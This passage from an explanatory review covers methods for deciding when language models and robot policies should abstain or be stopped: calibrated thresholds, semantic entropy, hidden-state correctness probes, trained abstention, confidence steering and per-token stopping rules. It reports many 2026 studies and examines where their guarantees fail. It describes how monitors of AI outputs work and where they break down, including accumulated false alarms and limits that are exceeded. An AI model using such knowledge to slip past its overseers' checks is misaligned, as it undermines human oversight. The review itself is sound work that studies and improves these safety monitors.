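| Llama-3.1-8B, one threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hierarchical | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, one threshold | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, hierarchical | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The single threshold exceeded the error limit about twice as often as the allowed 5%. A likely reason is that Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds and took the loosest that passed, without correcting for the number of tries. They attribute the excess failures to a loose bound with few calibration examples, but a loose bound should make failures less frequent. The error rate on the other half of the data also varies by chance, which adds some apparent failures. The hierarchical method corrects for the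 number of groups but not for trying 100 thresholds within each group, so its formal guarantee also seems to need that correction or a fixed testing order.

Most of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold to match the hierarchical method's coverage, the worst difficulty group exceeded the limit in 1.0% of splits for Qwen with either method, and in 2.0% against 2.2% for Llama. This isn't surprising, because they had defined the difficulty groups by ranges of the same score that the thresholds use. Groups based on something else, such as subject or language, would be a better test. The hierarchical method still has the advantage that it finds a safe level of coverage by itself, while the single threshold was set using that level.

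Separate thresholds matter more when the mix of groups changes. When half of the test questions were hard, instead of a third, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of splits for Qwen, while separate thresholds for each difficulty level never did. The single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% of splits when another model's scores defined the difficulty.

### When the score is poor

The bound holds even if the score is useless, but coverage can then fall close to zero. With a useless score, every threshold delivers a random selection of outputs, so the error rate stays close to the model's own. Qwen, for example, is wrong on 12.6% of the science questions, so it would fail a 10% limit at almost any threshold, and the system would deliver little or nothing.

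The same can happen with a good score if the model is too weak. On a harder set of questions, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% wrong, and no threshold could bring them within the 10% limit, so they answered nothing.

Salem and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen's answer was correct, and applied a single threshold to its score on the science questions. With the probe, Qwen answered only 5.0% of the questions, with an error rate of 1.3% among those answers. With the score based on its own probability, it answered 84.9%. They blame poor calibration for the probe's low answer rate, but calibration alone can't explain it, since rescaling a score doesn't change which outputs a threshold can separate. The probe probably gave some wrong answers scores as safe as those of right answers.

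## Can hidden states tell when a language model's answer is wrong?

Hidden states can partly indicate when an answer is wrong. On short factual questions, a probe that reads a language model's hidden states usually ranks right answers above wrong ones well enough to lower the error rate. But scores based only on the model's outputs sometimes do as well, and many errors remain among the questions the system still answers. A model's own choice to answer or abstain is a much worse guide to whether its answer is right.

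### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The system asks the question several times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. If they split into three meanings, in groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

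This score fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it names the same wrong author ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model had named the right one every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) call such answers "confidently wrong" in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They found many of them when Qwen3 4B answered TriviaQA questions. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so the error rate can't fall below the rate among answers with an entropy of 0.

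### Adding a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues therefore combined entropy with a probe. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer options). Another language model judged whether each answer was right. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to estimate the probability p that the answer will be right. A second logistic regression then combines the two signals:

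r = σ(a × entropy + b × (1 − p) + c)

Suppose training sets a, b and c to 1, 4 and −2.5, and two answers both have an entropy of 0. If the probe gives one answer a 90% chance of being right and the other a 20% chance, their risk scores are 0.11 and 0.67. A threshold on the risk score can therefore separate them, although a threshold on entropy could not.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones, averaged over the four models.

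| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Correctness probe | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Correctness probe and semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Correctness probe and a probe that predicts the entropy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where entropy had the blind spot, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910, while the probe alone reached 0.888. The combination also halved the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (the area above that of a perfect ranking) from 0.094 to 0.046.

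Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe consistently helps, but their results support this only for the weaker baselines. The combination had a higher AUROC than average log-probability in 10 of 12 pairs of model and dataset, but a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only 5. Its excess area was smaller than that of semantic entropy in 7 of the 12 pairs. Each test set had just 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

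They also tested how well each score met a target error rate. For targets from 5% to 30%, they chose the loosest threshold that met the target on 150 calibration questions and measured the gap between the target and the error rate on the test questions. The combination came closer than entropy alone in 5 of 12 cases. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the combination increased the average gap from 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points, even though it improved the ranking. Their procedure adds no margin for chance variation, which matters with so few calibration questions. The measure also counts an error rate below the target as equally bad as one the same distance above it.

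With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, by contrast, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved the risk-coverage curve and reduced the gap from 7.1 to 6.1 points. With the entropy-based scores alone, the model could answer hardly any questions while keeping its error rate below 15%, and the probe lowered this minimum. Results under a strict error limit can improve even when the AUROC falls, because they depend only on the safest answers, while the AUROC covers the whole ranking.

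None of this helped much on MedicalQA, where the models got only 17% to 23% of the answers right. For Gemma 3 4B, six of the seven methods had exactly the same gap, which suggests that they withheld every answer at every target.

The best argument for the probe is that it takes less compute. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing their meanings, and combining it with a probe doesn't remove that work. The probe in the last row of the table needs only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and on TriviaQA it nearly matches semantic entropy.

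### Trained abstention against a threshold

Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know. This is hard to compare with using a threshold, because the two approaches may abstain at different rates. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first model gives far fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, so Zhang and colleagues compare error rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

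At a fixed coverage c, they split the error rate into three parts:

error rate = r₀ / c − G_ans − [(1 − c) / c] × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstention. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model had got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a rule withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. G_dis is then 80%, and 160 of the remaining 700 answers are wrong, or 22.9%. If training also corrects a net 35 answers, G_ans is 5% and the error rate falls to 17.9%, but this further drop doesn't come from abstaining.

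They applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that in its standard form gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, 74.8% for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 59.5% for average log-probability. TruthRL had a lower error rate than the entropy threshold because it improved the answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%, not because it chose better when to abstain.

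Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and used a threshold to decide when they should abstain. Their probe is a logistic regression on the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer. They fitted a separate probe for each trained model. The table gives the error rate at TruthRL's coverage on the factual question sets TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

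| Model and dataset | Coverage | TruthRL | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained, entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 50.6% | 40.5% | 47.1% | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.7% | 29.1% | 34.3% | 23.4% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 72.7% | 16.2% | 23.2% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.5% | 37.3% | 41.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
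| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.1% | 31.5% | 29.9% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 78.1% | 15.4% | 18.1% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 77.5% | 33.6% | 38.9% | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 43.4% | 27.9% | 36.5% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 90.1% | 10.8% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| Average | | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

The accuracy-trained model with a probe had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was about 5 points lower. TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models. Compared with two other methods that train models to abstain, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had an average error rate 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower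 than UCPO. Even without accuracy training, the original model with a probe had a lower average error rate than either method.

On the original models, the probe was no better than semantic entropy, with average error rates of 31.5% and 31.3% respectively. It did better than semantic entropy after accuracy training, which often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. Fitting a new probe to the trained model largely avoided this problem.

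A threshold also lets the operator choose the coverage, which may be hard to do by adjusting the reward for abstaining. Versions of TruthRL trained with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 differed in coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, coverage was almost complete when the abstention reward was −1, the same as the reward for a wrong answer. It dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little as the reward rose further, so an operator who wanted 60% coverage might not be able to get it at any reward.

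The absolute error rates are still high. With the probe, Qwen3-8B withheld half its answers to Natural Questions, and a third of the rest were marked wrong. Some of those may have been right, since the automatic judge rejected 25 right answers in a sample of 300 outputs that people also checked. It made this mistake about equally often for each type of training, so the comparisons are more reliable than the individual rates. Zhang and colleagues also set each threshold on the test questions to match TruthRL's coverage. Their results therefore compare the scores but don't show how well a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

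### Asking the model to check its own answer

A self-check takes less compute than generating ten extra answers and doesn't require hidden states or labelled examples. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "True" as a confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this with two scores from the original pass, the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option.

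Phalod tested several small models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each cell gives the error rate at 80% coverage and then at 50%.

| Model and dataset | Average log-probability | Self-check | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 44.7%, 45.1% | 38.7%, 26.8% | 32.7%, 25.3% |
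| Qwen-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 48.5%, 46.2% | 43.1%, 32.1% | 37.4%, 29.9% |
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 36.9%, 36.2% | 27.1%, 12.1% | 23.5%, 14.8% |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 50.1%, 45.6% | 49.4%, 43.0% | 52.1%, 44.2% |
| Qwen-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 52.8%, 49.1% | 54.5%, 52.3% | 58.9%, 53.8% |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 44.4%, 39.2% | 39.5%, 35.1% | 37.5%, 25.7% |

On the science questions, the self-check was much better than the averaged score, especially at 50% coverage. But the summed score, which needs no second pass, had the lowest error rate in five of the six comparisons on those questions. Phalod takes this as a reason to doubt that the second pass is worthwhile.

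That comparison mixes up choosing an answer and deciding whether to abstain, which Zhang and colleagues separate. The self-check was applied to answers selected with the averaged score, while the summed score was applied to answers selected with the summed score itself. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, the self-check was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.759 against 0.693) but still had a higher error rate at both coverages, probably because selecting with the summed score gave more right answers to begin with. Applying the self-check to those answers would show whether it adds anything.

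The self-check can also do worse than chance. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, so the model tended to rate its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it when checking its answer, though Phalod's experiments don't establish that this caused the low score. Rewording the check raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

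### Do models act on their own confidence?

In the methods described so far, apart from abstention training, a rule outside the model makes the decision. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models already use an internal confidence signal when they decide for themselves. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model answers 1,000 factual questions with four options each and can't abstain. Kumaran and colleagues record the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy, and separately ask the model to rate its confidence in words.
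2. The model gets the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. Kumaran and colleagues alter the hidden states of one model, Gemma 3 27B, and measure how often it abstains.
4. They instruct the model to abstain when its confidence is below a stated threshold, and vary that threshold from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

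But abstaining didn't help GPT-4o much. It withheld 56.6% of its answers, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about 60% of its abstentions (337 of 566) were on questions it had answered correctly. Abstaining at random would have given about 64%. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's rescaled confidence, so a threshold on that number should have done far better than the model's own choices. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

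For the third phase, they took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v. They then steered the model by changing its hidden state h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

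A positive α pushes the state towards high confidence, and a negative α towards low confidence. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. Averaged over the layers where steering worked best, the strongest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The hidden state therefore influences whether the model abstains, but it's less clear that the direction represents confidence in the ordinary sense. Kumaran and colleagues built it from the gap between the model's preference for its best answer and its preference for abstaining, so moving the hidden state along it was almost certain to affect abstention. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift partly by the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the outcome the shift is supposed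 to explain.

Steering also changed how many questions Gemma answered much more than it changed the accuracy of those answers. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 40.8% of those wrong. When steered most strongly in the opposite direction, it answered 93% and got 46.3% of those wrong, an error rate only 5.5 points higher.

In the fourth phase, models followed the instructed thresholds only loosely. GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but with 80% confidence and a threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 rewordings and used the one that led to the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

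*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead of stating a threshold, and found an even weaker response. The frontier models it tested didn't adjust their stated confidence or their decisions about whether to answer. These findings may be compatible, because using a stated threshold is easier than working out the right one from a penalty. Either way, an operator can't rely on a threshold written in the prompt.

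### Components that favour answering or abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce this choice. At each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and small subnetworks called MLPs process the result. Each head and MLP adds a vector to the hidden state, so researchers can approximate its effect on the final choice separately.

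They measured the choice by a margin:

Δ = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain. The margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin is approximately the sum of the components' contributions plus a fixed term. If the fixed term were zero, contributions of +5 from early layers and −3 from late ones would give a margin of about +2, and the model would probably answer.

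Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter by giving each one an adjustable gate that can reduce its output to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close every gate. They call the components whose gates resisted this pressure the commit-abstain circuit. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the components.

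The models answered 27% of unanswerable questions, even though the margin was usually lower on these than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the components that promote abstaining, which tend to act in later layers than those that promote answering and correct them too weakly. Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also raised the abstention rate on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

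Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, which complicates this explanation. About 32% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering, and only about 3% switched the other way. The gates identify components that respond differently to answerable and unanswerable questions, but those components don't necessarily always push the model to answer.

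The contributions are still useful as input to an external rule. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on them to predict whether a question was answerable. It made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points more than using the sign of the margin, and cut the rate of wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. HaMI, an existing detector that uses full hidden states, averaged 79.2%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the circuit.

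All of these results concern whether a question can be answered, for example whether a passage contains the necessary information. They don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. If a model gives the wrong capital of Australia, even a perfect detector of unanswerable questions would miss the mistake, because the question can be answered.

### Readiness to answer is different from correctness

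Readiness to answer is the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain, while correctness is whether the answer matches the facts. The two are related, since models tend to abstain more when they're less confident, and less confident answers are more often wrong. But the model's internal signals for the two can differ.

Kumaran and colleagues found that a linear probe on Gemma's hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the model's rescaled confidence and 39% in its stated confidence. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was only 0.59. Phillips and colleagues' probes at a similar position did much better on TriviaQA, so Kumaran and colleagues' harder questions may partly explain the weak result. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse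 than those probabilities at predicting correctness.

Another 2026 experiment had models answer a question, state their confidence, and then choose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted correctness. After the researchers removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The pattern held for four ordinary models and four reasoning models.

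In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, even before the prompt mentioned abstaining, the hidden state after the answer contained information about whether the model would later abstain. The direction that predicted this choice was nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that predicted correctness. Moving a hidden state along one of two orthogonal directions does not change its score along the other. For example, suppose the first number in a vector measures readiness and the second measures correctness. A readiness probe would give (3, 2) and (3, −2) the same score, even though the first answer is probably right and the second is probably wrong.

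Readiness can help predict correctness even if the two are orthogonal. If they usually rise and fall together in real data, a high readiness score indicates that a right answer is more likely, just as height helps predict weight although a graph puts them on perpendicular axes. The stronger evidence against readiness as a predictor is that the part of stated confidence specific to the choice had almost no relationship with correctness.

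A probe for readiness therefore can't replace a probe for correctness. Using one for the other is a practical risk because readiness labels are easy to collect. An engineer only has to record whether the model abstained, while correctness labels require grading the answers. A probe trained on readiness labels could have an excellent AUROC and still be a poor basis for abstaining. For example, a probe that perfectly predicted GPT-4o's choices in Kumaran and colleagues' second phase would let through 43.4% of the answers, and 30.9% of those would be wrong.

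A better test is whether the probe separates right answers from wrong ones when the model is likely to give both. The zero-entropy answers from Qwen3 4B come close to this test because the model repeated them consistently whether they were right or wrong. The correctness probe often gave the wrong answers higher risk scores than the right ones.

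## When should a generator be stopped partway through an output?

Stopping a generator partway makes sense when finishing the output is worth less than doing something else. Language models, image generators and robot controllers all work in steps, and a monitor can compute a new risk score at each step. Stopping early saves computation. It also prevents harm if part of the output takes effect before the rest is generated, as when a robot arm moves or an agent runs a command. If the system holds back a text until it is finished, a check at the end prevents the same harm, so stopping early saves only computation.

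### How false alarms add up

As in Gao's example of an agent that goes through ten checks, each reading of the score is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that a rule has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and that the steps are independent. A correct output with 500 steps gets through all of them with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the rule stops 39% of such outputs. The total depends heavily on length:

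| Steps in the output | Correct outputs stopped |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% |

To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over 500 independent steps, the operator would have to reduce the rate at each step to about 0.01%.

Steps in a real output are not independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step over 500 steps, the share of outputs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the alarms all fall on the same few outputs, to 50% (500 × 0.1%), if no output has more than one. The operator therefore has to measure this share on whole outputs.

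### Smoothing, varying thresholds and whole sequences

Smoothing replaces each score with an average of recent ones, so that a single odd step doesn't set off the alarm. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) averaged over 50 scores, with the most weight on the latest, to monitor a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Smoothing also delays the alarm. If the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a plain average of 50 scores takes 25 steps to reach the threshold. If the weights fall linearly from the newest score to the oldest, it takes 15 steps.

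A threshold that varies with time helps when ordinary scores depend on the stage of the task. In one of Ward and colleagues' recordings, the score was low when the grippers were empty and rose when the robot tried to grab a cable, even before anything went wrong. A constant threshold has to allow for those peaks, so it can miss a score that is unusually high for an empty gripper. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to set a varying threshold, which is to take the average score of successful runs at each step and add a margin that is wider where those runs differ more. The margin is scaled so that the desired share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. The method is less useful if different runs reach the same stage at different times.

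The most direct remedy is to calibrate on whole sequences. The operator records the highest score in each correct sequence and sets the threshold from these maxima, using the same method as for single inputs. All the checks in a sequence then count as one, however closely they depend on each other. Ward and colleagues explain that the guarantee requires the sequences to be exchangeable, but not the steps within them.

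Setting the threshold takes many runs, because each run supplies only one number, even if it has thousands of steps. Ward and colleagues had seven normal runs for setting the threshold, and seven more normal runs and nine failed ones for testing it. With a 15% limit on false alarms, their best score flagged 95.1% of the failed runs and 12.1% of the normal ones, averaged over 32 ways of dividing the normal runs. But four of the five rival methods exceeded the limit, with false-alarm rates from 19% to 35%. Ward and colleagues suspect that the small number of runs caused this.

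The 95.1% also includes alarms that came too late, since the maximum covers the whole run. The score measures the uncertainty in the predictions of a separate world model, a network that predicts the next camera images and joint readings. It doesn't come from a robot controller's hidden states, because a technician was steering the robot remotely.

### A stopping rule for text

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat stopping as a choice between two rewards. A finished answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stopping earns a fixed reward r⊥ between 0 and 1, which represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to a better model. After t tokens y₁, …, y_t of an answer to question x, the value of continuing is

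V_t = P(the final answer is right, given x and y₁, …, y_t)

and the rule is to stop as soon as V_t < r⊥.

If r⊥ is 0.3 and a solution's chance of success goes from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.25, the rule stops it at the third reading. This is Chow's rule applied at every token, with 1 − V_t as the risk score. The paper says that a lower r⊥ makes the delivered answers more accurate, but this seems backwards. With a lower r⊥, the rule stops fewer answers, and in the paper's results accuracy rises as the rule stops more.

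If V_t were exactly right at every token, checking it often would do little harm. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and the rule stops an answer when V_t falls to 0.2 or below. Let s be the share of answers it stops. At most 20% of those would have turned out right, so even if all the others are right, 0.8 ≤ 0.2s + (1 − s), and s is at most 25%. The rule therefore stops at most 0.2 × 25% = 5% of all answers by mistake, or 6.25% of the right ones, however often it checks the score. A noisy score has no such limit, so in practice false alarms can accumulate with repeated checks.

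Even with a perfect V_t, the rule can stop too early, because V_t is the expected reward if the model continues to the end, which leaves out the option of stopping later. Suppose that r⊥ is 0.3 and V_t is 0.25, but the next few tokens will show whether the approach works. V_t has a one-in-four chance of rising to 0.85 and will otherwise fall to 0.05. Stopping now gives a reward of 0.3. Waiting, and then stopping only if V_t falls, gives an expected reward of 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.3 ≈ 0.44, before subtracting any penalty for the extra tokens.

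Davidov and colleagues compare their stopping rule with a single check at a fixed token. They prove that their rule is at least as good if answers with a low value can't recover before that token. They also prove that the rule is the best possible when the model is optimal, but this result has little bearing on real models, because an optimal model would give a right answer whenever one exists and so would hardly ever need to stop.

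To estimate V_t, Davidov and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on the final layer's hidden state. They labeled every token of a finished answer 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If similar partial answers end up right 70% of the time, the network's best prediction is therefore 0.7. They then set the threshold on held-out answers so that the rule would stop a chosen share of them, which controls coverage but not the error rate. On new answers, the share it stopped was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

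The largest gains were on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy of the answers that are still delivered when each method stops 90% of outputs.

| Model | No stopping | Best method before the answer | Best method at token 100 | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

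The rule also stops many right answers at this setting. Without the rule, Phi-3-mini solves 160 of 1,000 problems. With it, the model gives 100 answers, 64 of them right, so it loses 96 right answers, or 60%. Qwen loses 339 of its 430 right answers, or 79%. A milder setting is easier to justify on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Stopping 10% of Phi-3-mini's answers there raises its accuracy from 87% to 92%. Out of 1,000 answers, this stops about 58 wrong ones and 42 right ones.

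The comparison shows that one early reading works poorly compared with many. It doesn't show how much accuracy the system loses by not waiting until the end, because the rival methods all decide before the answer or at one early token, and none uses the finished answer.

The rule saves substantial computation. When it stops 90% of answers, it saves 92% to 95% as many tokens as a probe that stops the same share of answers before they begin. When it stops 10%, it saves 63% to 86% as many. On average, it stops an answer in the first half. A probe trained on either set of problems also worked well on the other, unlike Mrykhin and Malykh's probes, but both sets contain only math problems.

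### The time needed to read the score

Davidov and colleagues' probe processes only one vector per token, which takes very little time. Larger probes can use more of the network. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five probes on the hidden states of all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, for up to 96 tokens of each answer. The model answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and another language model judged whether the passage supported the answer. On 5,000 test questions, the AUROC was 0.744 for the simplest probe, which averages all the vectors, and 0.858 for the best, which combines the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers.

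Salehmohamed and colleagues propose running the probe at every token but don't test this. Running it once, on the whole answer, took between 1.55 and 6.66 milliseconds, which adds less than 0.2% to the 4.33 seconds spent generating the answer. At 4.02 milliseconds per reading, running the best probe after each of 96 tokens would take 0.39 seconds, or 9% of the generation time. A bigger problem is that the probe was trained on finished answers, so nobody knows how accurately it would score unfinished ones.

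### Is there time to react?

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) defines the warning margin as the number of tokens between the first reliable signal and the point at which the model commits to an answer. Dividing the margin by the generation speed gives the time available. A margin of 57 tokens at 30 tokens per second leaves 1.9 seconds, which is enough for software to block a command but not for a person to review it.

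Stopping a generator when its hidden states change sharply is a useful idea, but the evidence for it is limited. Phi-3-mini was given an arithmetic problem with a misleading definition of a "step", which led it to answer 48 instead of 36. Ruddell's measure of change in the hidden states rose sharply at token 37, 57 tokens before the model committed to its answer at token 94. That gap comes from this one problem and one model. With the same prompt, a version of Mistral 7B committed at token 10 without any such rise.

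That result came from choosing the most likely token every time. When Ruddell ran the problem 50 times with some randomness, the signal appeared in only 17 runs. Phi-3-mini committed to an answer in 48 runs, 31 of them without a warning. The preprint doesn't give the formula for the measure, so readers can't check these results or repeat them on other problems. The error is also unusual, because the prompt pushed the model into it. A mistake the model makes without that push may come with a different signal or none.

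A margin also means little without a false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first token of every output would have the longest possible margin but would be useless. Ruddell leaves testing different detection thresholds to later work.

### Robot policies

A robot can cause harm while its output is still in progress. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, returns a short series of movements, and repeats this until the task ends. Podolinsky and colleagues built a probe for two such models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. At each repetition, the probe averages the hidden states at one layer separately for each of two cameras and for the instruction, which gives a vector of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier repetitions, turns the vectors into a failure score. The network takes 0.12 milliseconds to run,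 while each repetition lasts 400 milliseconds in the main simulation.

To train the probe to give a warning, Podolinsky and colleagues needed to know when each failed run went wrong. They had Gemini, a model that can process video, mark the first visible mistake, or the point where a person would have taken over. They trained the probe only on steps up to that moment, because later steps show what a failure looks like once it has happened.

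This choice of which steps to label as failures mattered a lot. The measure was the share of failures caught at or before the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect probe would get 100%, and one whose output was unrelated to failure would get roughly 20%. On new runs of familiar simulated tasks, the probe reached 67.9%. It reached 49.7% when every step of a failed run was labelled as a failure, and only 24.1% when the label covered the last 2.4 seconds before the mistake and everything after it.

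A simpler score did just as well as the probe on familiar tasks, reaching 69.6%. It compares a step's Mahalanobis distance from successful steps with its distance from failed ones. The probe did better on most of the unfamiliar tasks. On a real robot arm, the probe reached 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones.

Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn then Test to set a threshold that met two requirements, a maximum share of successful runs with any alarm and a minimum share of failures caught in time. Each run counts once, however many steps it has. In one setting, they allowed false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs and required the probe to catch at least 35% of failures in time, with 90% confidence. The procedure found a threshold that met both requirements in 7 of 14 experiments and returned none in the rest. Where it found one, the average false-alarm rate was 10.4%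 and the probe caught 58.1% of failures in time. On tasks absent from both training and calibration, the probe caught 37.0%.

They compare this with the method based on whole-run maxima, which always returned a threshold here. That method's false-alarm rate exceeded 20% in 6 of the 14 experiments, and they warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But it only guarantees a limit on the average false-alarm rate, which was 19.2%. It also caught more failures in time (72.9%). Learn then Test is still the better choice for an operator who needs the limit to hold for one particular robot.

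The two limits also give a minimum for the chance that an alarm is right. If a share π of runs fail, the probe catches at least a share β of failures, and at most a share α of successful runs set off an alarm, then

P(failure, given an alarm) ≥ πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

With β = 35% and α = 20%, the guaranteed minimum is about 71% when 58% of runs fail, roughly as in the simulated experiments. It would be 8% if only 5% of runs failed.

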